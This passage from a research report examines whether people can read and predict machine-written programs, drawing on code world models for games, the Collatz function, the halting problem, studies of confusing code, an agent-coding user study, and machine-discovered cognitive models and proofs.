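With equal weights, the model predicts that the player is as likely to walk through the wall as to stop. With a weight of 2 on the wall rule, it predicts that the player will probably stop. The text of the rules is the same in both cases, so someone who understands both rules still needs the weights to know what the model predicts.

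In PoE-World, the text doesn't contain the 0.9 and 0.1 either. A rule only sets a value, such as a speed of −1. A separate part of the system then gives that value a high probability and the rest low probabilities, so the reader has to know how that part works.

Looking up the weights helps, but a single weight is hard to interpret on its own. If the pool contains two copies of the wall rule with a weight of 1 each, the chance of moving right is also 0.1, because 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 is again 0.009. The system penalizes the sum of the weights, so it doesn't favor one rule with weight 2 over two with weight 1. A reader who finds one wall rule with weight 1 might miss the copy a thousand lines further down and conclude that the model makes no clear prediction about walls.

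Weak rules can also mislead readers. A wall rule with a weight of 0.02 is above the threshold, so it stays in the program and looks as important as any other rule, but it lowers the chance of moving right only from 0.9 to about 0.896.

PoE-World also has rules that exclude impossible scenes, and their comments can mislead. One reads "Player's body must align with the center of the rope", but "must" is too strong, because the system accepts a scene that satisfies at least one of these constraints. Piriyakulkij and colleagues require only one because objects in video games sometimes overlap in unrealistic ways. As with AutoDoc's names, a comment can fairly describe its function and still give a false idea of what the system does.

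OneLife, the system in *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar formula but makes each rule's scope explicit. Each rule, called a law, has a precondition that determines when it applies and an effect that gives probabilities for particular features. One law might cover how zombies move when they are near the player. The system learned its laws from a single run through the survival game Crafter, in which it had no goals. It modeled 16 of 23 tested situations better than a strong baseline.

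Because the laws have explicit preconditions, a tool could list only those that apply to a given prediction, with their probabilities and weights, as the table above does for the wall example. The reader would have to do some arithmetic, but wouldn't have to search thousands of lines for a second wall rule. The weights would remain unexplained, because they reflect only how well the laws together fit the data, not why. Khan and colleagues use them both to eliminate false laws and to settle conflicts between plausible ones, so a low weight may mean that a law is wrong or that another law covers the same cases.

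### Coding agents and games without instructions

By 2026, coding agents could write and revise a world model as they played a game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) tests this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover without instructions. The paper's agent keeps a Python model of the game, checks it against everything observed so far and uses it to plan moves. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and had a mean score of 58.12%.

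The agent also simplifies its model to find rules that hold more generally, just as library learners select for a short description length. Simpler code may well be easier to read too, but the scores measure only how well the agent plays.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are a harder test of readability than Montezuma's Revenge, where a tool supplies labels like "ladder". In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to identify and name the objects itself. It may name something "key" because it guesses that it opens a door, and the name is misleading if that guess is wrong.

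*OPINE-World* (2026) compares different ways of organizing world-model code for ARC-AGI-3 games. One is a single block. Another has separate rules for each type of object, which seems the most readable. A more flexible version lets several types of object share an update where their interaction calls for it. With the same recorded play, the flexible version had the highest average accuracy on new steps. The version organized by object type used more text and was less accurate.

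Separate rules can be awkward when, for example, a player pushes a crate. The player moves only if the crate can move, and the crate moves only if the player pushes it. A shared update handles both movements in one place. With separate rules, the player's code has to check the space behind the crate and the crate's code has to check the player, so a reader has to read both and make sure they agree.

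Tidy code can also mislead readers about how much the model has learned. The same paper notes that a program can pass a check for separate rules while using the same function for several types of object, so the model appears to distinguish between types that it treats alike. The researchers had to examine the code itself to see how many distinctions it made.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) raises the possibility that a capable agent could do without a lasting program, keeping notes in English and writing small throwaway scripts when it needs them. People could then read the notes, but no single program would contain all the rules the agent relies on.

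### What supports the readability claims

Researchers often describe readability as an advantage of code. The 2024 paper *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* predicts that the approach will lead to "fast, interpretable and sample efficient" agents. Khan and colleagues say such work aims for models that are "interpretable, editable, and verifiable by humans". Bai and colleagues call code-based models "interpretable, exactly executable, and locally repairable", and Schwoebel and colleagues call theirs "human-readable".

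The experiments described here support the claims that code can run exactly and that a system can test and repair it. They measure agreement with recorded steps, success in games and the quality of plans. None of them tested whether people could read a model and find its mistakes, correct it or predict its output.

PatchWorld repairs its programs in response to specific failures, such as forgetting which walls are visible after a blocked move in a maze. A language model makes each repair by returning a complete replacement program. This shows that a machine can fix the code when it has precise error reports, but a person who had studied the previous version might have to check the whole program again.

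Bai and colleagues also tried adding a memory of text that had appeared in clearly identifiable situations. The programs then reproduced the environment's wording better but helped an agent less in choosing its actions. Without the memory, the agent succeeded in 76.4% of tasks on average across seven environments. The programs without the memory are probably also easier to read, because the reader sees rules instead of stored phrases, but the researchers didn't test this.

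The closest thing to evidence from readers is a comparison by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, who noticed that WorldCoder's program let the player fly and fire bullets. They don't say whether they noticed this by reading the code or from its predictions, and they were experts who knew the game and had built a competing system.

The gin rummy programs would suit an experiment on readability, because people know the rules and the tests have already shown that the code is wrong. Researchers could give experienced programmers the rulebook and a program, and count how many mistakes they find and fix in an hour. Another group could do the same with a list of failed tests. If the first group did nearly as well, that would suggest that programmers can find and fix the mistakes largely by reading the code. For weighted rules, one group could see only the rules and another could also see the weights,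 and both would predict whether the player will stop at the wall.

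## Does reading a program tell you what it will do?

A program can be hard to predict even if it is only a few lines long and has no weights. The rule from the start of the report, which halves even numbers and turns an odd n into 3n + 1, is the standard example. This Python function counts the steps it takes to reach 1:

```python
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
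            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        count += 1
    return count
```

Here `n % 2` is the remainder after dividing `n` by 2, and `//` divides whole numbers. A beginner can follow every line. But `steps(26)` is 10, `steps(27)` is 111 and `steps(28)` is 18, and nothing in the code suggests that 27 should differ so much from its neighbors. On the way from 27 to 1, the number climbs as high as 9,232.

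Nobody has proved that the function always finishes. Lothar Collatz conjectured in the 1930s that every starting number reaches 1. The conjecture would be false if some number led into a loop that doesn't include 1 or kept growing forever. Computers have checked every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10^21 without finding either. In 2019, Terence Tao proved a weaker result, which Quanta Magazine's *Mathematician Proves Huge Result on 'Dangerous' Problem* (2019) describes as showing that the conjecture is "almost" true for "almost" all numbers. Nearly every number eventually falls very far below where it started, but the proof allows for rare exceptions and doesn't guarantee that the rest reach 1.

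A small change to the rule can make its behavior provable. Vasilyev (2026), in *Up or down at every integer*, studies variants of the rule, and one of them replaces the middle of the loop with this:

```python
if n % 2 == 0 or n % 16 in (9, 15):
    n = (n + 1) // 2
else:
    n = (3 * n + 1) // 2
```

This version halves some odd numbers, rounding up, instead of tripling them, which affects an eighth of all whole numbers. It also combines each tripling with the halving that follows it. From 27 it reaches 1 in 8 steps (41, 21, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1), while the original rule takes 70 steps counted the same way. Vasilyev proves that this version reaches 1 from every starting number. The extra condition makes the code harder to read, because a reader can't see why 9, 15 and 16 appear in it, but it makes the program easier to predict.

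### What no general method can do

Deciding whether a given program will ever finish on a given input is called the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can solve it for every program. To see why, suppose that someone has written a function `halts` that always gives the right answer. A programmer can then write:

```python
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
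            pass
```

The last two lines run forever. If `halts` returns True for this function, the function runs forever, and if `halts` returns False, the function finishes at once. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` can't exist. Careful reading doesn't get around this if the reader follows a fixed procedure, because a computer could follow it too.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951. According to Rice's theorem, no general method can answer any yes-or-no question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a function squares its input. Take any program `p`, with its input already filled in, and write:

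```python
def test(n):
    p()
    return n * n
```

No tool can tell, for every function, whether it squares its input, because such a tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program `p` finishes, we could give the tool a function that runs `p` and then returns its input squared. This function squares its input if `p` finishes, and never returns anything if `p` doesn't. Similar arguments show that no tool can always tell whether a function ever returns a negative number, or whether two functions always give the same result. So no general method can confirm that a refactored program still does what the original did, or that a function rebuilt from its description matches the one described.

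The theorems rule out a single method that is right about every program, but programmers settle particular cases all the time. An automatic tool can also be useful if it is allowed to answer "don't know". One such tool, the T2 Temporal Prover, can show that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, are easy. So are questions with a time limit, such as whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps, because you can run it for that many steps and see.

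The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite. A program that doesn't depend on outside inputs must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and if it returns to one, it will repeat itself forever. But a memory of just a million on/off cells has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so waiting for a repeat is impractical.

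### Why most programs are easier, and what still defeats readers

Most loops that people write have some quantity that shrinks on each pass. The list-doubling program calls itself on a list one element shorter each time, so a reader can be sure without running it that it will reach the empty list. In `steps`, the number can go up as well as down, and nobody has found another quantity that always shrinks.

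Sometimes what a program does depends on code elsewhere. DreamCoder's `count_to` adds 1 until the value equals its endpoint. Counting from 0 to 3 works, but counting from 5 to 3 goes 5, 6, 7 and never stops. DreamCoder's list-subtraction program avoids this because it always counts from 0 to the length of a list, which can't be negative. A reader who looked only at `count_to` couldn't tell whether it would stop when that program used it.

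Programs that remember things are harder still. This Python function looks as if it adds an item to a new list:

```python
def add(item, items=[]):
    items.append(item)
    return items
```

The first call, `add(1)`, returns `[1]`. The next call, `add(2)`, returns `[1, 2]`, because Python creates the empty list once and reuses it. Each call's result therefore depends on all earlier calls, which may be anywhere in the program.

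As with the rules in PoE-World, the number of possible interactions in a program grows much faster than the number of parts. A reader may understand each of a program's 20 on/off settings, but those settings have more than a million combinations. What a program does can also depend on inputs that aren't in the code, such as a file, the time of day or a reply from a language model.

### How people misread short code

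People make mistakes even without these difficulties. In the experiment that Le and colleagues reused, students gave the exact output of functions shorter than 15 lines only about 40% of the time.

Gopstein and colleagues looked for the smallest patterns that make programmers misread code, which they call atoms of confusion. According to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), they took candidate patterns from code known to be confusing, such as winning entries in a contest for obscure C programs. Programmers then worked out by hand what short snippets do, and a pattern counted as confusing if their answers differed from what the code does. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) reports that the 73 participants misunderstood code with these patterns significantly more often than equivalent code without them.

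Misleading indentation is one way to produce this effect, as in this C code:

```c
if (a > 0)
    if (b > 0)
        x = 1;
else
    x = 2;
```

In C, an `else` belongs to the nearest `if` before it, so `x` becomes 2 when `a` is positive and `b` isn't. The layout suggests instead that `x` becomes 2 when `a` isn't positive, but if `a` is 0, `x` doesn't change. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024), a study of programmers' brain responses, also uses the indentation of an `else` as its example.

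Such patterns are common. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* cites a count of more than 3.6 million in existing software, about one every 23 lines. Programmers were 1.13 times as likely to comment on them as on other code, so they seem to notice the danger only slightly. In the Java experiment, participants were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make a mistake on seven of the 14 patterns tested. Studies of Java projects have also linked these patterns to more bugs, according to *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025).

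People may misread invented functions in similar ways. In DreamCoder's notation, `$0` refers to something different inside a λ than outside it, much as an `else` can belong to a different `if` than the layout suggests. The experiments on C and Java didn't test this notation.

If a formula could measure how hard code is to understand, researchers could add it to a library learner's score. Scalabrino and colleagues examined 121 candidate measures and found that none correlated significantly with how well people understood code, according to *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020). The candidates included the number of lines and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. `steps` has a cyclomatic complexity of only 3.

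*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) evaluates a newer measure, Cognitive Complexity, and notes that combining measures worked better than using one at a time but still didn't fully capture understanding. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* describes Cognitive Complexity as apparently the only measure with a validated positive correlation.

The question is hard to answer partly because researchers measure understanding in different ways. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) lists the time people take, the share of questions they answer correctly, their own ratings and physical signals such as eye movements. A person can read a snippet quickly, rate it as easy and still get its output wrong, as could easily happen with the indentation example.

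### What programmers know about code an agent wrote

Programmers now often ask coding agents to write features for them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately programmers could describe the resulting code. The 14 participants were two undergraduates, six graduate students and six professional engineers. Each added two features to a web application for managing conference submissions. One controlled who could see which details of a paper, and the other suggested eligible reviewers.

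Participants had 25 minutes for each feature, using Claude Code for one and Aporia, the researchers' own tool, for the other. Both ran on the same language model, but Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the design, keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one. Afterwards, participants described the rules their code followed, without access to the code. The researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did.

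With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules that participants described contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. Participants described about ten rules per feature, so they made a little more than one mistake per person with Claude Code and about one for every two people with Aporia. One participant wrote that users with no connection to a paper could see nothing, but those users could open its PDF because the code had no check there. Participants also left out rules that were in the code, an average of 2.57 with Claude Code and 1.71 with Aporia, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

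The study didn't test reading alone. Most participants checked the code mainly by trying out the application, and they answered from memory, so some mistakes may be due to forgetting. The sample was small, and the researchers who built Aporia also ran the sessions and scored the answers. Still, the participants had requested these features themselves minutes earlier. People who inherit an agent's code without helping to design it would probably know less about it.

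Describing the code also changed how some people felt about it. Participants rated their confidence before and after the questions. The two ratings were fairly consistent for Aporia (a correlation of 0.70). For Claude Code, the correlation was 0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero in a sample of 14. Seven participants voiced doubts about the Claude Code version while describing it, and one said they should have spent more time on it.

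### Measuring whether a policy is interpretable

A control policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, such as which job a machine should do next. Researchers sometimes search for policies written as programs, or fit a program to imitate a neural network, because they expect people to understand the program better. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives this example from a scheduling program:

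```
if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0: MWR
```

`MWR` gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. `AO` is high when many operations are available, `ST` is high when operation times vary a lot, and the other letters stand for further measurements. The researchers explain that the rule chooses `MWR` when `AO` is high and `ST` is low.

The explanation has the direction right but doesn't give the value at which the rule switches. When `AO` is 0.5 and `LD`, `AM` and `JD` are all 0, the program chooses `MWR` as long as `ST` is below 0.87. If `AM` and `JD` are 0.5 instead, the limit falls to 0.41. A reader can work out one decision with a calculator. But each choice changes which jobs are waiting, which affects later decisions, so a reader who understands the line still can't tell from it how late the last job will finish.

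The researchers call such programs human-readable but leave user studies to future work. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites earlier user studies in which people found decision trees more interpretable than "oblique" trees. An ordinary tree tests one measurement at a time, while an oblique tree tests a weighted sum of measurements, as the scheduling rule does.

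User studies are expensive, so the same 2025 paper proposes measuring how much time and memory a policy takes to reach a decision. The researchers had to translate all policies into a common language first to get meaningful comparisons. Time is a sensible stand-in for the work of stepping through a program by hand, and it would be much longer for `steps(27)` than for `steps(26)`. But giving every variable a misleading name would change neither measurement.

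*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) uses language models to measure how interpretable a program is. One model describes the program in English, and another tries to rebuild it from the description. The score, called LINT, is the similarity between the original and the rebuilt program. The researchers tested it on programs they had obfuscated, which they assumed were less interpretable, and these programs scored lower. They said they knew of no earlier systematic evaluation of whether policies written as programs are interpretable.

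LINT should catch convoluted code, but a high score doesn't mean people can predict what the program will do. One model could describe `steps` in a sentence, and another could rebuild it almost exactly from that description, even if neither could tell whether `steps` always finishes.

Language models may also be reasonable stand-ins for people in some respects. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* cites a comparison in which the places where a model gave the code low probability matched those where confusing patterns affected people's brain responses. This supports using models to find confusing spots, but it does not show that a model's score predicts what a person will understand.

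### Predicting without reading

People can also learn what a program will do without reading it, most simply by running it on test inputs. If the tests pass, the program gave the right answers on those inputs, under those conditions. Random tests support a broader conclusion. As with rules missing from a world model, 200 tests can easily miss a rare mistake, but 3,000 have only about a 5% chance of missing one that affects one input in 1,000. This holds only for inputs of the same kind as the tests, and a test suite that calls `add` just once would never reveal its problem. The computer checks of Collatz's rule don't settle the conjecture either, however many numbers they cover, since other conjectures, such as Pólya's, held for every number people had tried and later turned out to be false.

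Another approach is to write programs in a restricted language in which every program stops. Such a language might allow loops over a list or a fixed number of repetitions but no `while` loops. A function built from `fold`, which goes through a finite list once, also stops if the operation it applies to each element stops. A program that is certain to stop can still give a wrong answer or take too long. For example, a loop that counts to 2^64 at a billion steps per second would take about 585 years.

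A restricted language also can't express some programs directly. A programmer could limit Collatz's rule to 100 steps, but the function would then stop before reaching 1 from 27, which takes 111 steps.

The strongest guarantee comes from a proof that a program has a particular property for all inputs. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding such properties for every program, but a programmer or an automatic tool can still look for a proof about one program. The proof covers only the stated property, however. For example, a sorting function should always return a list in ascending order, but so does a function that always returns an empty list. The stated property must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

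Many proofs are now checked by computers rather than human readers. A small program called a proof kernel checks every step, so people don't have to trust the software that found the proof. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) uses a kernel to check the conjecture that three consecutive numbers are never all "powerful", and confirms it for all numbers below 10^14. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors appears at least twice, so 8 and 9 are powerful but 7 and 10 aren't. As the paper states, no finite check can settle the conjecture.

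A proof can be correct without helping people understand much. In September 2026, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reported on a 166-page proof by OpenAI's model about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians believed the proof was correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano, who also worked on the AlphaEvolve experiments, said "the paper doesn't teach us much".

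In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Two independent groups have examined the Lean verification and found it correct, but other specialists had yet to review it, according to Superinteressante's *Matemático da Anthropic prova Hipótese de Riemann, maior problema da matemática* (2026). Alpöge said he didn't yet fully understand the more than 250,000 pages of mathematics behind it, according to Ta Nea's *Έλυσε η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον μεγαλύτερο μαθηματικό γρίφο των τελευταίων 167 ετών;* (2026).

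Someone still has to check that the statement proved is the one people care about. The project on powerful numbers dealt with this by using verbatim a formal statement that a community of mathematicians had already published. Checking a statement usually takes far less reading than checking its proof, because the statement is much shorter.

The same applies to software tests, which also state what a program should do, but people often skip them. Eleven of the 14 participants in the Aporia study said they didn't always engage with the tests their assistants produced, and one admitted to asking for tests and then not really looking at them. Participants rated Aporia's tests 3.3 out of 5 for usefulness and its list of decisions 4.4. Kasibatla and colleagues think the list scored higher because people could take it in at a glance.

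## Can people read abstractions from domains they do not yet understand?

Invented functions are easiest to read when people had already invented them. DreamCoder's `map`, `fold`, vector operations and inverse-square law were already in textbooks, so readers only had to recognize them. These rediscoveries are good evidence that the system can find useful concepts, but weak evidence that people can read its libraries.

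### What the physics run can show

For the physics experiment, Ellis and colleagues took 60 laws and mathematical identities from "cheat sheets" for the American high-school AP exam and medical-school entrance exam. They generated numbers that obey each equation and gave DreamCoder only arithmetic and general list functions such as `map` and `fold`. After eight rounds of learning, it found 93% of the equations.

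This set-up provided several things that a researcher in an unexplored field would lack. A short equation had generated the data for every task, and the data contained the right quantities, such as two masses and the distance between them. The set-up also used Planck units, in which the constants in Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force both equal 1. The strength of the force is then m₁m₂/r² in one law and q₁q₂/r² in the other, so a system that looks for shared code can easily find the form they have in common.

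The readers also had the concept already. In simplified form, the shared function is:

```
(λ (λ (λ (/ (* $0 $1) (* $2 $2)))))
```

A physicist recognizes this function at once. Someone who has never studied physics sees two numbers multiplied together and divided by the square of a third. They can follow the code and predict that 6, 2 and a distance of 2 give 3, but they can't tell from the code why the distance is squared. The usual explanation is that an influence spreading evenly from a point covers a sphere, whose area grows with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance the influence is a quarter as strong.

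Recognition also depends on the reader's field. Someone who works with satellite images would recognize (a − b)/(a + b) as a standard measure of vegetation cover, where a is reflected infrared light and b is reflected red light. Someone who works in optics would recognize it as the contrast between bright and dark bands. Most other people would see only a difference divided by a sum, and a label like `f9` wouldn't help them.

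Researchers who study neural networks have the same advantage. Williamson mentions a small network that learned to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. Researchers found that it used the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. They could recognize it because mathematicians have used it for two centuries.

DreamCoder learned some concepts that people may not know. Given the text strings `-00:16:05.9`, `-00:19:52.9` and `-00:33:24.7`, it inferred a pattern and produced `-00:93:53.2` as another example. Ellis and colleagues say that people can readily learn such concepts from a few examples, but they report no test of this. Many people would read these strings as negative times and would not write 93 for the minutes. DreamCoder's concept seems to be an arrangement of digits and punctuation. A reader who assumed that the program was about time would misread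 it, because negative times fit the three given strings but not the code.

A test of unfamiliar concepts can use established ones, as long as they are new to the reader. Researchers could show DreamCoder's vector functions to people who have never learned about vectors, then ask them what the functions return for new inputs and what they might be useful for.

### Programs for a field without an accepted law

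Cognitive scientists have studied how people and animals learn from rewards for a long time without agreeing on a model. In a typical experiment, called a bandit task after the slot machine, a person or animal repeatedly picks one of several options, and the rewards change over time. The standard model stores a value for each option and moves it part of the way toward each new reward:

```
value = value + rate * (reward - value)
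```

If the value is 50, the rate is 0.5 and the reward is 90, the new value is 70. Neural networks often predict the next choice better than hand-written models like this one, so the hand-written models probably miss something, but it is hard to extract from a network.

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to look for programs that predict choices. The programs outperformed the best existing models on data from each of three species. Castro and colleagues say that scientists can readily interpret the programs as hypotheses about how people and animals think.

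In a follow-up, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that predict choices in five data sets, one each from people, monkeys and fruit flies and two from rats. They first searched only for accurate predictions. On average, the best programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks did. These programs had comments and familiar variable names, but the researchers found them repetitive and overwhelmingly long. One kept track of 20 variables from trial to trial.

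The researchers then ran further searches for simpler programs. Each search rejected any program whose accuracy fell below a fixed floor. They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, an old formula from software engineering:

```
volume     = (total operators + total operands) × log₂(distinct operators + distinct operands)
difficulty = (distinct operators / 2) × (total operands / distinct operands)
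effort     = volume × difficulty
```

Operators are symbols like `=` and `+`, and operands are names and numbers. Ignoring brackets, the standard rule above has an effort of about 84. The line `value = reward`, which overwrites the old value, has an effort of about 2. The formula ignores how well the names are chosen, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the simplified programs to be more readable. Software then compared the old and new versions on random inputs, and 41 of 43 rewrites passed.

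The table shows how the researchers judged the results. The second column gives the floor as a share of the best program's improvement over the hand-written model.

| Program | Improvement it had to keep | Average effort, relative to the most accurate program | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | No floor | 100% | Hard to interpret |
| High floor | 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
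| Medium floor | 75% | 14% | Fully understandable with moderate effort |
| Low floor | 50% | 10% | Readily understandable |

These verdicts come from the people who built the system, including Nathaniel Daw and Kevin Miller, who had worked on models of choice for years. Kasenberg and colleagues report no test with outside readers. Producing the programs took 12 searches of up to 100,000 steps for each data set, followed by the researchers' own analysis. The researchers also built one combined program by hand for each data set, although they say that people could interpret the individual programs without it.

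### What the researchers learned from the programs

In the human experiment, people pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. When the researchers first read the programs, the rule for updating the chosen key's value looked like the standard one. They then used software that deletes or simplifies one piece of a program at a time and measures how much worse its predictions get, and found that the old value could be replaced by the latest reward. So specialists misread a short, well-commented program in their own field until they experimented with it.

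The values of the other keys drift toward an average of recent rewards. A made-up example shows a surprising consequence of combining these two rules. All values and the average start at 50, and every gradual update goes halfway to its target. Someone presses the same key twice and gets 40 points the second time.

| First reward | Standard rule: this key | Standard rule: other keys | Discovered rule: this key | Discovered rule: other keys |
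|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 55 | 50 | 40 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 | 40 | 47.5 |

Under the standard rule, a high first reward makes the person more likely to press the same key again. Under the discovered rule, it makes the other keys look better, so the person is more likely to switch. The researchers looked for this pattern in the data and found that the most recent reward encouraged people to repeat their choice, while rewards from two to ten trials earlier encouraged them to switch.

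Two of the programs also contained an unusual rule under which a single switch to another key could completely erase a habit. Standard models predict that the longer someone has pressed the same key, the more likely they are to return to it after one switch. In the data, the chance of returning rose with the length of the run up to five presses and fell for longer runs.

These are some of the best examples of people learning something new from machine-written code. The researchers worked out a consequence that isn't obvious from the code and found that it held, so they had understood what the rules do. But the patterns were in the same data sets that the programs came from, so finding them doesn't show that people's minds work this way. Kasenberg and colleagues call the programs candidate hypotheses and say the real test is whether they predict the results of new kinds of experiment.

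Even a simplified program can contain parts that add little or nothing to its accuracy. In one of the rat experiments, each choice led by chance to one of two intermediate outcomes, which determined how likely a reward was. The programs typically contained both a "model-based" part, which takes the link between choices and outcomes into account, and a "model-free" part, which repeats choices that were rewarded before. The researchers could usually remove the model-free part with little or no loss of accuracy, but someone who read the program with that part included would conclude that rats do both.

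The programs are easier to understand because they use the field's own vocabulary, such as "learning rate" and "perseveration". In the monkey experiment, a new image occasionally replaced one of the three that the monkeys could choose from, and the monkeys tended to try it. Earlier models explained this by giving the new image a high starting value. Eight of the nine simplified programs instead changed how novelty and reward interact, typically with a separate "novelty trace" that fades by itself. This separation goes against an established theory, but specialists can follow it because they already know what novelty and value mean. DreamCoder had no such vocabulary to draw on. The language model's vocabulary may also steer the search toward ideas that are easy to express in existing terms.

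Symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits a set of data, is another route to readable models. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) applied equation discovery to human learning in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*. Under the standard rule, a reward 10 points above expectations always raises the value by the same amount, whereas in a nonlinear model the effect can depend on what the person expected. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* presents SPICE, a tool that first fits neural networks to people's choices and then looks for equations with few terms.

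Kasenberg and colleagues point out that existing symbolic-regression methods need people to supply the functions and operations an equation can contain. Readers then know all the parts, as with the 2015 handwriting model, but the system can't find a law that needs a part nobody thought of. Because scientists need more than a good fit, *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds evaluation steps that cognitive scientists normally carry out themselves.

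### Proofs that people trust without understanding

Mathematicians have more experience than most with results that machines produce and people can't follow. Williamson argues that proof served for centuries as a stand-in for understanding, because mathematicians rarely had one without the other. He thinks proof has become a less reliable sign of understanding over the last 50 years.

The mathematician William Thurston's main example is the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to thousands of cases in the 1970s, and a computer checked them. Thurston thought the controversy that followed showed that people also wanted to understand the proof, and that it had little to do with whether the theorem was true.

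A more extreme example is the problem of whether every whole number can be colored red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one color. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this coloring is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof that it is impossible takes up 200 terabytes, and Williamson puts it at trillions of lines. At one line per second, a person would need more than 30,000 years to read a trillion lines, and would probably be no closer to understanding why the coloring becomes impossible at 7,825.

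Machine-written proofs in Lean may be closer to a learned library. They usually consist of many smaller statements that build on each other, and some could express new ideas that people would want to know. A proof kernel can confirm that each statement follows from the others, but it can't pick out the ones worth learning.

Even a search far too long for people to follow can produce something short. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) questions whether the language model in FunSearch understood anything about cap sets, since the results came from testing a huge number of candidate programs. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, agrees that the models had no advanced knowledge of the problem. The researchers could still read some of the programs and notice a symmetry. Williamson and his colleagues worked out in several days why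 an AlphaEvolve program kept finding large hypercubes.

Both are encouraging, but the readers were mathematicians looking for structures of a familiar kind. The 2024 paper also gives reasons to suspect that FunSearch can miss some simple programs, so a search that returns only convoluted code may have missed a simple idea.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess has provided a direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its neural network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

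Each concept was a pattern in the numbers inside the network, not a piece of code. The researchers found these patterns by comparing, for example, the moves AlphaZero preferred with worse alternatives. To check that a concept was teachable, they used it to train a weaker version of the network and tested whether that version then chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also looked for concepts more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

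The grandmasters first solved chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to work out each one from the positions and moves. Schut and colleagues describe one concept that was learned and one that wasn't.

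The study is small and doesn't describe a control group. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they got used to this kind of puzzle, or because the later puzzles happened to be easier. A second group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would help separate these explanations.

The experiment also tests learning rather than reading. The grandmasters saw examples without a definition, while someone who opens a learned library sees definitions, often without examples. People usually learn new mathematics from both, and a function like `unfold_list` might be much easier to learn from ten well-chosen inputs and outputs than from its code.

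### Can people learn any useful abstraction?

An optimist would say that every concept was once unfamiliar. Vectors were new in the nineteenth century, and students now learn them in a few weeks. On this view, if an invented function is useful enough, someone will work out what it does, name it, and teach it with examples and exercises. The grandmasters' improvement and the patterns that Kasenberg and colleagues found in people's choices support this, because in both cases people learned at least some of the new ideas.

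But students and teachers also filtered the concepts in textbooks. Vectors survived because people found them useful and could learn them, while many other notations and ideas disappeared. An invented function only has to make a machine's programs shorter or more accurate. A computer can easily update 20 variables on every trial, but a person can keep only a handful in mind. A function may also save many symbols without helping people answer any question they care about, and "three plus a product" is probably an example.

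The evidence for this more pessimistic view includes the high-floor programs, which specialists often couldn't fully understand, and the Pythagorean triples proof. The 97.6% of chess concepts that the filter removed are weaker evidence, because a neural network, not a person, failed to learn them. The network may be bad at learning some concepts that people would find easy, and vice versa.

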